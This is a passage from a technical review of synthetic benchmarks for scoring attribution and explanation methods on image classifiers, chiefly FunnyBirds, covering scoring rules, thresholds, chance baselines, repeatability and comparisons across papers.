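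The evaluator could again remove parts in groups, and call a part irrelevant only if removing it makes little difference whichever other parts are missing. This is probably too strict for FunnyBirds. Training on incomplete birds teaches a network to use any part that is left, so nearly every part would matter in some combination and only the background objects would remain irrelevant. Testing single parts and pairs is a reasonable compromise, though it would miss cases where any one of three parts can replace the other two.

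Expressing the drop as a percentage of the logit causes a different problem. If removing a part lowers the logit from 10 to 9, the drop is 10 per cent and the part counts as relevant. Adding 100 to the logits of all classes changes neither the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits, nor the predictions. But the same removal now lowers the logit from 110 to 109, a drop of 0.9 per cent, and the part counts as irrelevant.

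Ordinary training doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, so the 5 per cent test may be strict for one network and lenient for another. The B-cos network is an exception because Hesse and colleagues trained it with binary cross-entropy, which turns each logit into a probability separately and so constrains its level. Its unusually low background independence may therefore partly reflect the scale of its logits.

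Looking only at the logit for one class can also hide a change in the prediction. Suppose removing a part leaves the logit for class 1 at 10 but raises the logit for class 3 from 6 to 11. The model now predicts class 3, yet the part counts as irrelevant because the logit for class 1 hasn't dropped. Measuring the margin between the class and its closest rival solves both this problem and the previous one. Here the margin falls from 4 to −1, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't affect it. Adding a constant doesn't affect probabilities either, but they are less suitable because they hardly change when the model is very confident.

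The rule also treats parts that count against the class as irrelevant. If removing a part raises the logit from 10 to 12, the logit has not dropped, so the part is irrelevant under this rule even though the model responds strongly to it. Myana and colleagues instead define a part as irrelevant if removing it *changes* the logit by less than 5 per cent, so this part would be relevant.

The right version depends on what the explanation's list is supposed to contain. If it is supposed to contain evidence for the class, naming a part that lowers the score deserves a penalty. If the evaluator took absolute values before making the list, it contains everything that affects the score in either direction, and the penalty is unfair. *AttributionLab* avoids the ambiguity by keeping the signs. It compares positive values in the map with the pixels that raise the score, and negative values with the pixels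 that lower it. A third comparison ignores the signs. An evaluator could do the same with bird parts by keeping two lists, one for parts whose removal lowers the logit by at least 5 per cent and one for parts whose removal raises it by that much.

Finally, any cutoff turns a small difference into a large one. With a cutoff of 1.5 per cent instead of 5, the tail in the toy example would become relevant, and the distractibility of {tail, wings} would rise from 0.8 to 1. Reporting the score at several cutoffs would show whether the ranking of methods depends on the cutoff.

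Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compare the size of the drop in the model's output directly with the importance that the explanation assigns, without applying a cutoff. One of their measures, similarity, adds up the smaller of the two numbers for each item, so a perfect match scores 1 if both sets of numbers sum to one. In the toy example, the beak accounts for 53 per cent of the total drop, the wings for 40 per cent and the tail for under 3 per cent. The attribution map, scaled in the same way with the body and empty scenery left out, assigns them 41, 15 and 30 per cent. The similarity is only 0.61, although the same map reached a completeness score of 0.9 with a well-chosen threshold.

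Adding a constant to the logits has no effect on this approach, because it uses the difference between two outputs. It still removes one item at a time, so it has the same problem with interchangeable parts. It also needs a rule for negative numbers, because the similarity measure assumes that importance is never below zero.

### Weighing importance instead of counting parts

Before FunnyBirds, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) measured misplaced importance in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. They used computer-drawn scenes of three to ten simple shapes on a plain gray surface. The network receives an image and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The question determines which object matters, so the same image can have different correct explanations. The dataset has 10,000 images, 39,761 simple questions about a single object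 and 100,000 complex ones.

Their main score, relevance mass accuracy, is the share of the map's total importance that falls on the correct region:

Mass accuracy = (sum of values inside the region) / (sum of values in the whole image)

Unlike distractibility, mass accuracy needs no threshold and penalizes importance placed anywhere outside the correct region, including on empty scenery. In the earlier attribution map, the beak and wings hold 92 of the 200 units, so mass accuracy is 0.46 if they are the correct region. Adding 1,800 units on empty scenery lowers mass accuracy to 0.05 but leaves the completeness score at 0.9.

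As with the similar score in XAI-TRIS, a map that highlights only a small piece of the region gets a perfect mass accuracy. Such a map is less likely to get a perfect score on a second measure, relevance rank accuracy. If the object covers 500 pixels, the evaluator takes the 500 pixels with the highest values and calculates the share that lie on the object. This share is both the precision and the recall of the selection, because the selection and the object have the same number of pixels. Relevance rank accuracy is also less sensitive than mass accuracy to a few extreme values.

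Arras and colleagues scored each map against two regions, the object in the question and all the objects together. On simple questions, Integrated Gradients put 71 per cent of its importance on the right object and 97 per cent on objects of any kind, so about 26 per cent fell on the wrong objects and 3 per cent on the background. For Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, the figures were 85 and 96 per cent. Arras and colleagues chose the settings that gave each method its highest scores, so these are best-case results.

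But importance on the wrong objects isn't necessarily an error. To find the tiny cyan sphere, the network has to distinguish it from the other shapes, and it may respond to them as it does. Arras and colleagues checked their assumption with questions about color, whose answers can only come from the object itself. The scores of the three best methods rose by at most 0.02, and the researchers concluded that the network focuses mainly on the object in the question. This is weak support, because the network also has to find an object to answer a question about its color. Removing the other objects one at a time and running the network again would have been a more direct test. The correct region also leaves out the objects' shadows, which Arras and colleagues acknowledge the network could use to recognize shapes.

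*AttributionLab* uses the same idea as mass accuracy but adds a measure of what the map omits. If *a* is a pixel's value in the map and *g* is 1 for relevant pixels and 0 for others, the two scores are:

Soft precision = Σ|*a* × *g*| / Σ|*a*|

Soft recall = Σ|*a* × *g*| / Σ|*g*|

For a map without negative values, soft precision is identical to mass accuracy. Suppose a map gives an image's four relevant pixels values of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and gives two irrelevant pixels 0.5 each. The relevant pixels add up to 2.5 and the whole map to 3.5, so soft precision is 0.71. Soft recall is 2.5 out of 4, or 0.63. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67.

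The two scores help diagnose what is wrong with a map. In the tests with hand-set networks, Grad-CAM found most of the pixels that raised the network's score, but enlarging its coarse map to the size of the image blurred it and lowered its precision. DeepSHAP, which is designed to separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, had a different fault. It located the relevant pixels well enough to pass when the comparison ignored signs, but it failed when the signs had to be right.

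Soft recall is harder to justify for trained networks. It gives a perfect score only if every relevant pixel has the maximum value. This makes sense for a network designed to count every pixel equally, but a trained network may need only a corner of a wing. The experimenters also scale all values in the map to lie between −1 and 1 before computing soft recall, so a single extreme pixel can shrink the others and lower the score. For bird parts, it would be sensible to measure coverage by counting parts and to report soft precision alongside distractibility.

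### Pasting objects into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019) used a different method, which doesn't require deciding how important any feature is in absolute terms. They cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. There are ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each pairing. They trained one network to recognize the object and another to recognize the scene.

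The object gives no information about the scene, so it should matter much more to the object network than to the scene network. Yang and Kim confirmed this by restoring the original scenes without the objects. The object network's accuracy fell from 91.1 to 9.7 per cent, about the level of guessing, while the scene network's rose from 94.0 to 95.5 per cent.

Their model contrast score is the average importance of the object region in the object network minus its average importance in the scene network. They had considered only requiring explanations of the scene network to give the object little importance, but noticed that a map of zeros would then seem to do well. Such a map has a model contrast score of 0 because it assigns the object region zero importance for both networks.

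This solves the problem of trivial explanations, but the score measures only the difference in the object's importance between the two networks. A method that gives the object an importance of 0.9 for one network and 0.6 for the other gets the same score as a method that gives 0.3 and 0, although the first wrongly highlights the object for the scene network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues likewise list this benchmark's reliance on comparing models as a limitation.

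Another score, the input dependence rate, needs only the scene network. It is the share of images in which a region receives less importance when it contains the pasted object than when it contains the original scenery. Choosing regions at random gives about 50 per cent. The score assumes that the object matters less than the scenery it covers. Accuracy rises when the objects are removed, which supports this assumption on average, but not for every image.

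For the third score, the input independence rate, Yang and Kim altered the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it hardly changed any of the network's outputs. They then checked whether the importance of that region changed by less than 10 per cent. Most methods failed on over 80 per cent of the images, highlighting a dog that had almost no effect. A map with the same positive value everywhere would pass every time, so this score isn't meaningful by itself.

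Grad-CAM did well on all three scores. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network, kept highlighting the dog's edges when the dog no longer mattered. The order was almost reversed in CLEVR-XAI, where Guided Backpropagation put 58 per cent of its importance on the correct object and Grad-CAM put only 9 per cent there.

The small size of the objects probably explains much of Grad-CAM's poor result. When Arras and colleagues considered only objects covering more than 1,000 of the image's 16,384 pixels, Grad-CAM's mass accuracy rose from 0.09 to 0.29 and its rank accuracy from 0.17 to 0.55. Yang and Kim's objects were a third to a half the size of the scene, large enough for a coarse map to locate. The plain gray background of CLEVR-XAI may also have helped Guided Backpropagation, since nearly all the edges in such an image belong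 to objects. But edges alone can't account for its score, because about four-fifths of the importance it placed on objects fell on the one in the question, so its maps also depended on the question.

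## What the scores have shown about explanation methods

In 2023, Hesse and colleagues produced the first large set of results by scoring 24 pairings of a network and an explanation method. They applied six general methods to each of three ordinary networks: the convolutional networks VGG16 and ResNet-50, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They also tested two methods made for transformers and four models designed to be easier to explain. Later papers have run the same tests on newer methods. These results suggest that the best methods find the parts that matter fairly reliably but are much worse at ranking them by importance.

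### Coverage and distractibility in 2023

These are six of the 24 pairings, ordered by completeness score:

| Network and method | CSDC | PC | DC | D | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| BagNet, own explanation | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
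| ProtoPNet, own explanation | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| ViT-B/16, Input×Gradient | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Integrated Gradients adds up how strongly the logit responds to each pixel as a blank image gradually turns into the real one. Input×Gradient uses only the response at the real image and multiplies it by the pixel's value. On the vision transformer, Input×Gradient misses about a quarter of the best-matching sufficient set and selects 57 per cent of the irrelevant items. Grad-CAM misses about the same share on that network but selects only 9 per cent of the irrelevant items.

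BagNet classifies small patches of the image separately and adds up the results, so a map of those results serves as its explanation. It had the best overall average in the study. Hesse and colleagues suggest this is because an attribution map, which gives each pixel its own number, suits a model that processes regions almost independently.

All six general methods had higher completeness scores on VGG16 than on ResNet-50. For Integrated Gradients, nearly all of the difference comes from distractibility, since its average coverage was 0.92 on one network and 0.91 on the other. LIME's coverage was slightly higher on ResNet-50. The explanations may have been less precise on ResNet-50, but the 5 per cent rule for irrelevant parts can also be stricter for one network than for another, depending on the general level of the logits. Comparing methods on the same network avoids this problem. The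 order of the methods also changes between networks. Input×Gradient scored higher than RISE on VGG16 (0.84 to 0.79) but lower on ResNet-50 (0.58 to 0.70).

### What distractibility adds for ProtoPNet

ProtoPNet covers sufficient sets as well as Integrated Gradients does on VGG16, with both averaging 0.92 on the three coverage scores. But ProtoPNet's explanations include 42 per cent of the irrelevant items, compared with 3 per cent for Integrated Gradients, so their completeness scores differ by 0.20. An evaluation that didn't measure irrelevant parts would miss this difference.

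In a separate check of 1,000 ProtoPNet patches, Hesse and colleagues found signs of the same fault. 26.3 per cent of the patches touched no bird part, although some may have been on the body, which doesn't count as a part. Only 510 touched a part that also appeared in the matching prototype. In the other cases, a person would struggle to see the resemblance, because ProtoPNet might pair a beak with a wing.

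They ran a similar check on counterfactual visual explanations, which are meant to show why a network chose one class over another. This method takes pictures of two classes, looks for the swaps between their internal features in the network that most change the prediction, and highlights the regions involved. Swapping one beak for another makes sense to a person, but swapping the area around an eye for a neck doesn't.

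Explanations of VGG16 contained an average of 1.65 senseless exchanges when the two birds differed in one part and had the same viewpoint, and 2.75 when they differed in about four parts. When the viewpoint also differed, the averages fell to 1.30 and 2.62.

Both checks measure whether an explanation makes sense to people, not whether it is true of the network. A network might really treat a patch of neck like the area around an eye, in which case the explanation would be accurate and the fault would lie in the network.

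### Ranking parts and distinguishing classes

FunnyBirds has two further scores. Single deletion (SD) is the rank correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, between the importance an explanation gives each bird part and the drop in the class logit from removing that part. Target sensitivity (TS) is the share of tests in which the importance shifts to the right parts when the evaluator asks for an explanation of a different class. Random importance values would score about 0.5 on either.

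The attribution map in the earlier worked example ranks the parts in the order beak, tail, wings, eyes, feet. Removing the parts from the toy model gives the order beak, wings, tail, eyes, feet. The two orders differ only in the swap of tail and wings, so the rank correlation is 0.9 and SD is 0.95.

For target sensitivity, the evaluator chooses two other species that each share two parts with the bird in the image. Suppose the bird shares its beak and tail with species A and its wings and feet with species B. The explanation for A should give the beak and tail more importance than the explanation for B does, and the reverse should hold for the wings and feet. Hesse and colleagues use only images where removing the beak and tail lowers the network's logit for A more than removing the wings and feet does, and where the opposite is true for B.

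Many methods did well on target sensitivity. Six of the 24 pairings scored above 0.9, and BagNet reached 0.99. Methods did less well on single deletion. Excluding LIME and ProtoPNet, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.79, which correspond to rank correlations between 0.02 and 0.58. RISE on the vision transformer had the highest of these scores, but its completeness score was only 0.78.

The code correction described earlier raises ProtoPNet's SD from 0.24 to 0.75, and only three of the other pairings from 2023 score higher. ProtoPNet therefore ranks the parts about as well as the best methods in the study, but it still marks far too many of them as important.

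### Averages that include missing scores

The overall FunnyBirds score is the mean of completeness, single deletion and target sensitivity. The mean is misleading when missing scores count as zeros, as they do for LIME, which averages only about 0.3 as a result.

Attention rollout has no target sensitivity score, and Hesse and colleagues count it as zero. On the vision transformer, this lowers the method's average to 0.52, even though its completeness is 0.81 and its SD of 0.76 is one of the highest in the study. Input×Gradient averages 0.57 on the same network, although it scores lower on both of those measures (0.54 and 0.51).

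Rollout's zero is partly justified. The test requires one map to give a pair of parts strictly more importance than the other map does, so rollout's identical maps would fail every time. That failure matters to someone who wants to know why the network preferred one species to another, but not to someone who only wants an explanation of the predicted class. LIME's zeros are less justified, because they result only from the decision to treat its output as a mask.

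Ties may also explain why PIP-Net, a prototype network, scored exactly 0.00 on target sensitivity. Turbé and colleagues, who tested it, conclude that its prototypes often fail to highlight the features that distinguish the classes. But an explanation that highlighted parts at random would pass about half the tests. A score of zero is more likely if PIP-Net gives both pairs of parts the same importance, perhaps none, when explaining species it didn't predict.

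### Newer methods

*SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) introduced a classifier that compares an image with a few stored training images of each class. The classifier is built from B-cos layers, which allow the score for a class to be divided exactly among the pixels. Turbé and colleagues (2025) tested ProtoFM, which places a small prototype classifier on top of a visual foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from a huge collection of images. They left the large network unchanged and trained only about a million parameters.

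The two methods from 2026 explain existing networks. *ConEx* builds a heatmap from named concepts, such as "yellow beak". Myana and colleagues developed Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), which limits the influence of isolated spikes in the gradient.

| Method | CSDC | D | Completeness | SD | TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet (2023) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| SIC | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
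| ProtoFM | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| ConEx, ResNet-50 | – | – | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| ERIG, ResNet-50 | 0.968 | 0.872 | 0.907 | 0.608 | 0.985 |
| ERIG, VGG16 | 0.974 | 0.978 | 0.970 | 0.698 | 0.955 |

SIC and ERIG on VGG16 have higher completeness scores than BagNet, but none of the newer methods in the table matches BagNet's 2023 SD.

Which prototype network is best depends on the score. ProtoViT has a slightly higher SD than ProtoFM (0.75 versus 0.72), but its distractibility is only 0.40. Turbé and colleagues also measured consistency, which is whether a prototype always corresponds to the same bird part. PIP-Net scored a perfect 1.00, ProtoFM 0.65 and ProtoViT 0.00. PIP-Net's prototypes are therefore the easiest to name, but its explanations leave out most of what the network needs for its prediction.

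### Who ran the tests

In all four papers, the people who proposed the method also ran the benchmark and chose the comparisons. This was partly true even in 2023, since one of the 24 pairings used X-DNN, a type of network Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth had introduced two years earlier. That pairing ranked in the middle, with an overall score of 0.79.

Authors often take the scores for older methods from the 2023 table. In the SIC paper, every score for ProtoPNet, BagNet and B-cos matches that table. Reusing scores saves work and is reasonable when the test images and procedure stay the same, but it also repeats mistakes. Wolf and colleagues compare SIC's SD of 0.72 with the faulty 0.24 for ProtoPNet, but SIC's score is worse than ProtoPNet's corrected 0.75.

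Myana and colleagues appear to have copied the Integrated Gradients results from the 2023 table, since each individual score matches the 2023 value and has a zero in the third decimal place. The results for the other four methods they compare with ERIG must be new, because that table didn't include those methods. They used the networks supplied with the benchmark, which makes the copied scores more comparable with the new ones. A different reference image or number of steps could still account for some of ERIG's lead over Integrated Gradients.

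The comparison in *ConEx* has a different weakness. ConEx beats all five of its competitors on all three scores, but the experimenters chose these five because they had done best in pixel-deletion tests on photographs. That rule excluded Integrated Gradients, which scored 0.86 for completeness and 0.98 for target sensitivity on ResNet-50 in 2023, compared with 0.78 and 0.92 for ConEx. The paper's figures for RISE and Grad-CAM probably come from new runs, because they differ from those of 2023. For instance, Grad-CAM's target sensitivity on ResNet-50 is 0.68 instead of 0.78. ConEx also received the five bird parts as its concepts, which gave it an advantage because its explanations used the same units as the benchmark.

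Even the formula for the overall average can change between papers. Turbé and colleagues report an average of 0.92 for ProtoFM and conclude that it outperforms all 24 pairings from 2023. Their figures give 0.92 only if the average also includes accuracy and background independence. BagNet scores higher than ProtoFM with either formula. The 2023 formula gives BagNet 0.90 and ProtoFM 0.88, and the newer one would give BagNet 0.94.

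### How much room is left

The next table compares the best results from 2023 with the best from the two 2026 papers. It covers only methods that explain an ordinary network.

| Network | Completeness, 2023 | Completeness, 2026 | SD, 2023 | SD, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.97 (absolute Integrated Gradients) | 0.97 (ERIG) | 0.75 (Grad-CAM) | 0.71 (SmoothGrad) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.87 (absolute Integrated Gradients) | 0.91 (ERIG) | 0.59 (Integrated Gradients) | 0.64 (ConEx) |
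| ViT-B/16 | 0.92 (absolute Integrated Gradients) | 0.93 (ERIG) | 0.79 (RISE) | 0.78 (SmoothGrad) |

On VGG16, coverage and distractibility scores have been close to their maximum since at least 2023. That year, taking the absolute values of Integrated Gradients gave the same completeness score as ERIG does now. ERIG has a clearer advantage in target sensitivity, where it scores 0.955, compared with 0.84 for the absolute values. Scores on ResNet-50 have more room to improve, mainly in distractibility. Small differences near the maximum mean little, because retraining a network can shift some scores by several hundredths.

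A high completeness score is also easier to get than it may seem. The evaluator sets the threshold using the correct answers, and an explanation that only outlined the bird could score 0.93 in a scene with 20 background objects. Methods may be nearing the benchmark's maximum score before they have become precise.

Ranking has improved much less. On VGG16, ERIG covers 97 per cent of the best-matching sufficient set and selects only 2 per cent of the irrelevant items, but its SD of 0.698 corresponds to a rank correlation of only about 0.40. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the gradients for many noisy copies of the image, ranks the parts slightly better on both VGG16 and the vision transformer, although its completeness scores are much lower.

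Hesse and colleagues suggest that SD scores may be low because the methods cannot convey the relative importance of different regions, or because an attribution map is too simple to describe what the network does. Wolf and colleagues instead suspect the scoring, because adding up the values inside a part favors large parts. Nobody has shown that this causes the low scores, but dividing each sum by the part's area would be an easy test.

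Another likely reason is that some of the order is hard to predict and matters little. SD gives the same weight to the order of two parts whether removing each one lowers the logit by 40 and 30 per cent or by 2 and 1 per cent. If only one of the five parts has a large effect, an explanation that ranks it first but orders the other four at random has an expected SD of 0.75. If two parts have large effects and the explanation ranks both correctly but orders the other three at random, the expected SD is 0.90. In FunnyBirds, removing one part usually leaves enough of the bird to identify the species, so many of the drops in the logit may be small.

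Some scores around 0.75 may therefore come from explanations that reliably find the most important part. This can't explain scores close to 0.5 unless nearly all the drops are negligible. Evaluators could check whether this is happening by publishing the sizes of the drops, or by calculating SD only from pairs of parts whose effects clearly differ.

ConEx carries out its own version of single deletion (SD). It blanks out the region where it has located each concept, measures how far the class probability falls, and weights that concept in the final map accordingly. With the bird parts as concepts, this is close to what SD measures, yet ConEx's score of 0.64 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.28. The blanked regions may be inaccurate or look unfamiliar to the network, and a probability near 100 per cent can barely change even when the logit drops.

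### Bird silhouettes

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested importance more directly in 2026, in a paper that proposed no new explanation method. They used 1,010 black-and-white FunnyBirds silhouettes of each of 47 species. They trained new final layers on an otherwise unchanged ResNet-50, which reached an F1 score of 0.89. They then applied six explanation methods: RISE, LIME, KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient.

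As described earlier, they compared each explanation's values directly with the drops from removing the parts. They used three measures. The first is similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. The second measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is lower for better explanations. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, its formula is:

KL = Σ *g* × log(*g* / *e*)

Here *g* is a part's true share of the importance and *e* is the share the explanation assigns to it. The third measure is a version of the area under the curve (AUC), which measures whether relevant locations receive higher values than randomly chosen ones. It depends only on the order of the values.

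The measures can disagree sharply about the same explanation. In this example, one explanation gives nothing to a part that matters slightly, and the other makes no distinction between the parts:

| | Beak | Wings | Tail | Similarity | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True importance | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | | |
| Explanation that omits the tail | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Explanation that treats all parts alike | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

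The first explanation is clearly more informative and scores better on similarity, but it scores worse on KL because KL severely penalizes giving zero importance to anything that has an effect. The size of the penalty also depends on the constant in the formula, here one ten-billionth. A method that concentrates importance on a few regions can therefore rank first on one measure and last on another.

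LIME is especially prone to this problem because it can give whole segments of the image little or no importance. Silhouettes are also difficult for both LIME and KernelSHAP. Both methods explain an image in segments, which the experimenters produced with an algorithm that groups neighboring pixels of similar color. Every pixel inside a silhouette has the same color, so there is no color difference to separate a wing from the body. KernelSHAP also had only 25 samples per image, compared with 1,500 for LIME.

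Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude from this experiment, and similar ones on time series and tables of numbers, that current methods have significant limitations. Some of the error in LIME's and KernelSHAP's explanations of silhouettes may come from the segmentation. Repeating the test with segments that follow the true outlines of the parts would show how much.

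## Testing whether the benchmark can be trusted

Users of a benchmark need to know how inaccurate its scores can be. It should give nearly the same scores when someone repeats the evaluation, and it should give low scores to bad explanations. Its results should agree with other sound measures and should not depend heavily on how the evaluator removes a part. If researchers want to use it to choose explanation methods for photographs, the methods that do well on artificial images should also do well on natural ones. FunnyBirds has some evidence on each of these points, though parts of that evidence are limited.

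### Repeating the evaluation

Hesse and colleagues checked repeatability in two ways, using only Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient. They compared two training runs of each network with different random seeds. They also scored the original networks on 2,500 test images instead of 500. The table gives the largest change in each score.

| Score | New training run, VGG16 and ResNet-50 | New training run, ViT-B/16 | Larger test set, all three networks |
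|---|---|---|---|
| CSDC | 0.020 | 0.066 | 0.039 |
| PC | 0.020 | 0.120 | 0.106 |
| DC | 0.066 | 0.126 | 0.053 |
| Distractibility | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.058 |
| Single deletion | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.032 |
| Target sensitivity | 0.071 | 0.060 | 0.013 |
| Overall | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.009 |

They conclude that the framework is quite stable and that 500 images are enough. That conclusion is fair for the overall score, but much less so for the individual checks. Each coverage check makes up one eighteenth of the overall score, so a change of 0.126 in the deletion check moves the overall score by just 0.007.

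The preservation check is surprisingly sensitive to the test set. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, it was 0.94 with 500 images and changed by 0.079 with 2,500. It can't exceed 1, so it must have fallen to about 0.86. Random differences between the birds in each set would typically change a score this high by only 0.01 or 0.02. The drop may instead come from the threshold. If the evaluators chose it again for the larger set, a slightly higher value would have shortened the lists of important parts, which lowers the preservation check and tends to raise distractibility. Publishing the threshold with each score would make this easy to verify.

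These figures suggest ignoring overall leads below about 0.02 on the two convolutional networks and 0.04 on the vision transformer. For a single coverage check on the transformer, even a lead of 0.1 could disappear after retraining. By this standard, the 2023 study clearly shows that Integrated Gradients beats Input×Gradient on the transformer (0.82 to 0.57 overall), but it doesn't settle the order of the pairings just below BagNet, several of which scored between 0.82 and 0.86.

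The limits are rough because each is based on two methods and a single retraining. They may also be too strict for comparing two methods on the same network. Retraining the transformer changed one method's overall score by 0.035 and the other's by 0.039. The published figures don't give the directions of these changes, so the gap between the methods changed by either 0.004, if both scores moved in the same direction, or 0.074, if they moved in opposite directions. An evaluator who retrains the network a few times should therefore report one method's lead over the other for each run.

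Hesse and colleagues also noticed that scores changed more when accuracy did, and they suggest using the change in accuracy as a guide to stability. Accuracy is easy to measure, but their suggestion is based on only three networks.

Repeating an evaluation with the same networks tests only the code and the instructions. In 2026, Lei You repeated the evaluation of RISE with the released networks and the official settings, and got single deletion scores of 0.558, 0.726 and 0.788. The published values are 0.56, 0.73 and 0.79.

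### Scores that chance can produce

A score means little unless we know what a worthless explanation would get. An explanation that names everything or nothing gets a completeness score of 0.5 in the toy example, but random lists of bird parts score higher.

The toy model needs the beak and wings, and its scene has five irrelevant items: the tail, the eyes, the feet and two background objects. An explanation that names two of the five bird parts at random includes 1.2 irrelevant ones on average, so its expected distractibility is 1 − 1.2/5 = 0.76. The next table adds distractibility and completeness to the CSDC averages given earlier for random lists:

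| Bird parts named at random | CSDC | Distractibility | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Completeness keeps rising as the list gets longer. FunnyBirds uses the threshold that best balances coverage and distractibility, so if a method put random values on the bird and nothing elsewhere, the threshold would be low enough to include all five parts. The fair chance level for such a method is therefore 0.70. A random baseline should go through the same threshold selection as the real methods, or its score will be too low.

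Chance levels also depend on the scene. With 20 background objects instead of two, the distractibility of a random pair of parts rises from 0.76 to 0.95. Evaluators therefore need to calculate the baseline on the actual test images rather than reuse one from another dataset.

Once the chance level is known, a simple rescaling makes scores easier to read:

Adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

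The adjusted score is 0 for chance performance and 1 for a perfect explanation. In the toy example, {beak, wings, eyes} has a completeness score of 0.9. The chance level for three parts is 0.66, so its adjusted score is 0.70. The score for {tail, wings}, which is wrong about the model, falls from 0.73 to 0.31.

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) reported such a baseline in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. They tested explanation methods on artificial tables of numbers and included a method that outputs random weights. In one experiment, the random method scored 0.002 on faithfulness, which correlates a feature's weight with its effect on the output, while the best real method scored 0.799. On monotonicity, another popular metric, the random method scored 0.525 and the six real ones scored between 0.517 and 0.562, with LIME below the random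 method. Without the baseline, a reader might have thought a method that scored 0.55 worked moderately well, when the metric hardly distinguished the real methods from random weights.

Besides random lists, it would be useful to report FunnyBirds scores for a random map and a plain outline of the bird. Another baseline could reuse the explanation of a different bird, giving each part the importance it had there. If that scored almost as well as the bird's own explanation, the method's explanations would reflect birds in general rather than the specific prediction.

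### Agreement with other measures

Another way to test a benchmark is to see whether it agrees with measures built on different principles, but reliable ones are hard to find. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite several studies of metrics that need no answer key, and report that every study found many widely used metrics unreliable or unstable. They compare scoring explanations without an answer key to judging how well an algorithm has grouped data when nobody knows the true groups. Disagreement with such a metric therefore isn't strong evidence against a benchmark.

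In May 2026, Domeniconi and colleagues instead used synthetic images to judge the metrics. The six classes in their *Where's Waldo?* dataset are filled and empty circles, squares and triangles. They varied the color, angle, size and position of the shapes, making some very small, and used different backgrounds for the training and test images. They applied ten attribution methods to four networks: ResNet18, VGG11, Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny.

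Testing the metrics required a reference score for the quality of each map. For the shapes, this was the cosine similarity between the map and the shape's true outline, filled in where the shape is filled. A repeat of the experiment on FunnyBirds used the FunnyBirds overall score as the reference. A metric did well if its scores correlated strongly with the reference.

One of the candidates was their own metric, ARCC. It is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

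- ROAD, which compares the effect of removing the least important pixels with that of removing the most important ones, filling the gaps with a noisy blend of the surroundings.
- Coherency, which is high if the method produces a similar map for an image masked by its first map.
- One minus complexity, which is high if the map highlights only a small part of the image.

ROAD uses only the order of the pixels. When the experimenters took the eighth root of every value in one map, which makes weak areas look much stronger, ROAD stayed at 0.71 while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

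ARCC had the highest correlation with the reference on the shapes. On FunnyBirds, the correlations for ARCC and ROAD were too close to rank. Average Drop, the metric that rewards highlighting everything, had the lowest correlation on both datasets. These correlations are described as Pearson in the text, but a caption refers to Spearman, so it is unclear whether they compare the scores themselves or only their order.

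This experiment assumes most of what it would need to show to validate FunnyBirds. Domeniconi and colleagues state that the two references are supposed to capture the true quality of a map, but if a reference is biased, a metric with the same bias will correlate well with it. The cosine score probably favors maps that cover a whole shape, even when the network uses only part of it. Suppose a network recognizes a filled triangle from one corner that covers a quarter of its area. A map that highlights only that corner has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the whole triangle. A map that highlights the whole triangle and an equal area of background scores 0.71, although it describes the network less accurately.

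The result for Average Drop is more informative, because there is independent evidence that this metric is poor. A nearly uniform map can score well on it. Average Drop ranks last on both FunnyBirds and the shapes, which use quite different answer keys. This is modest evidence that the FunnyBirds score measures something real. A stronger test would use a network whose workings are known in advance, like the hand-set color counter in *AttributionLab*, but nobody seems to have built one that recognizes birds.

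### Removing parts in a different way

Distractibility and single deletion both depend on how the network's output changes when a part is removed. If another reasonable way of removing the part changed the output differently, the scores would partly reflect the choice of removal method.

Lei You's experiments from August 2026 provide some evidence on this. They tested DECAF, an explanation method that compares an image with a copy in which one part has changed. It reveals the two images in stages, starting from the same uninformative picture, and records how the difference between the network's outputs for them changes. Differences in the same direction as the final one count as evidence that the part is important.

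The simplest explanation in the study skips the stages and ranks the parts by the size of the final difference. When the test used the same rendered removals as this ranking, the rank correlation was 1.00 on VGG16, 0.98 on the vision transformer and 0.76 on ResNet-50. This method should score well because it measures what the benchmark measures, so the test checks that good explanations can get high scores. The correlation is probably lower for ResNet-50 because the ranking ignores whether the output rose or fell. If removing a part sharply raises the logit, this explanation ranks the part near the top, but the benchmark ranks it at the bottom.

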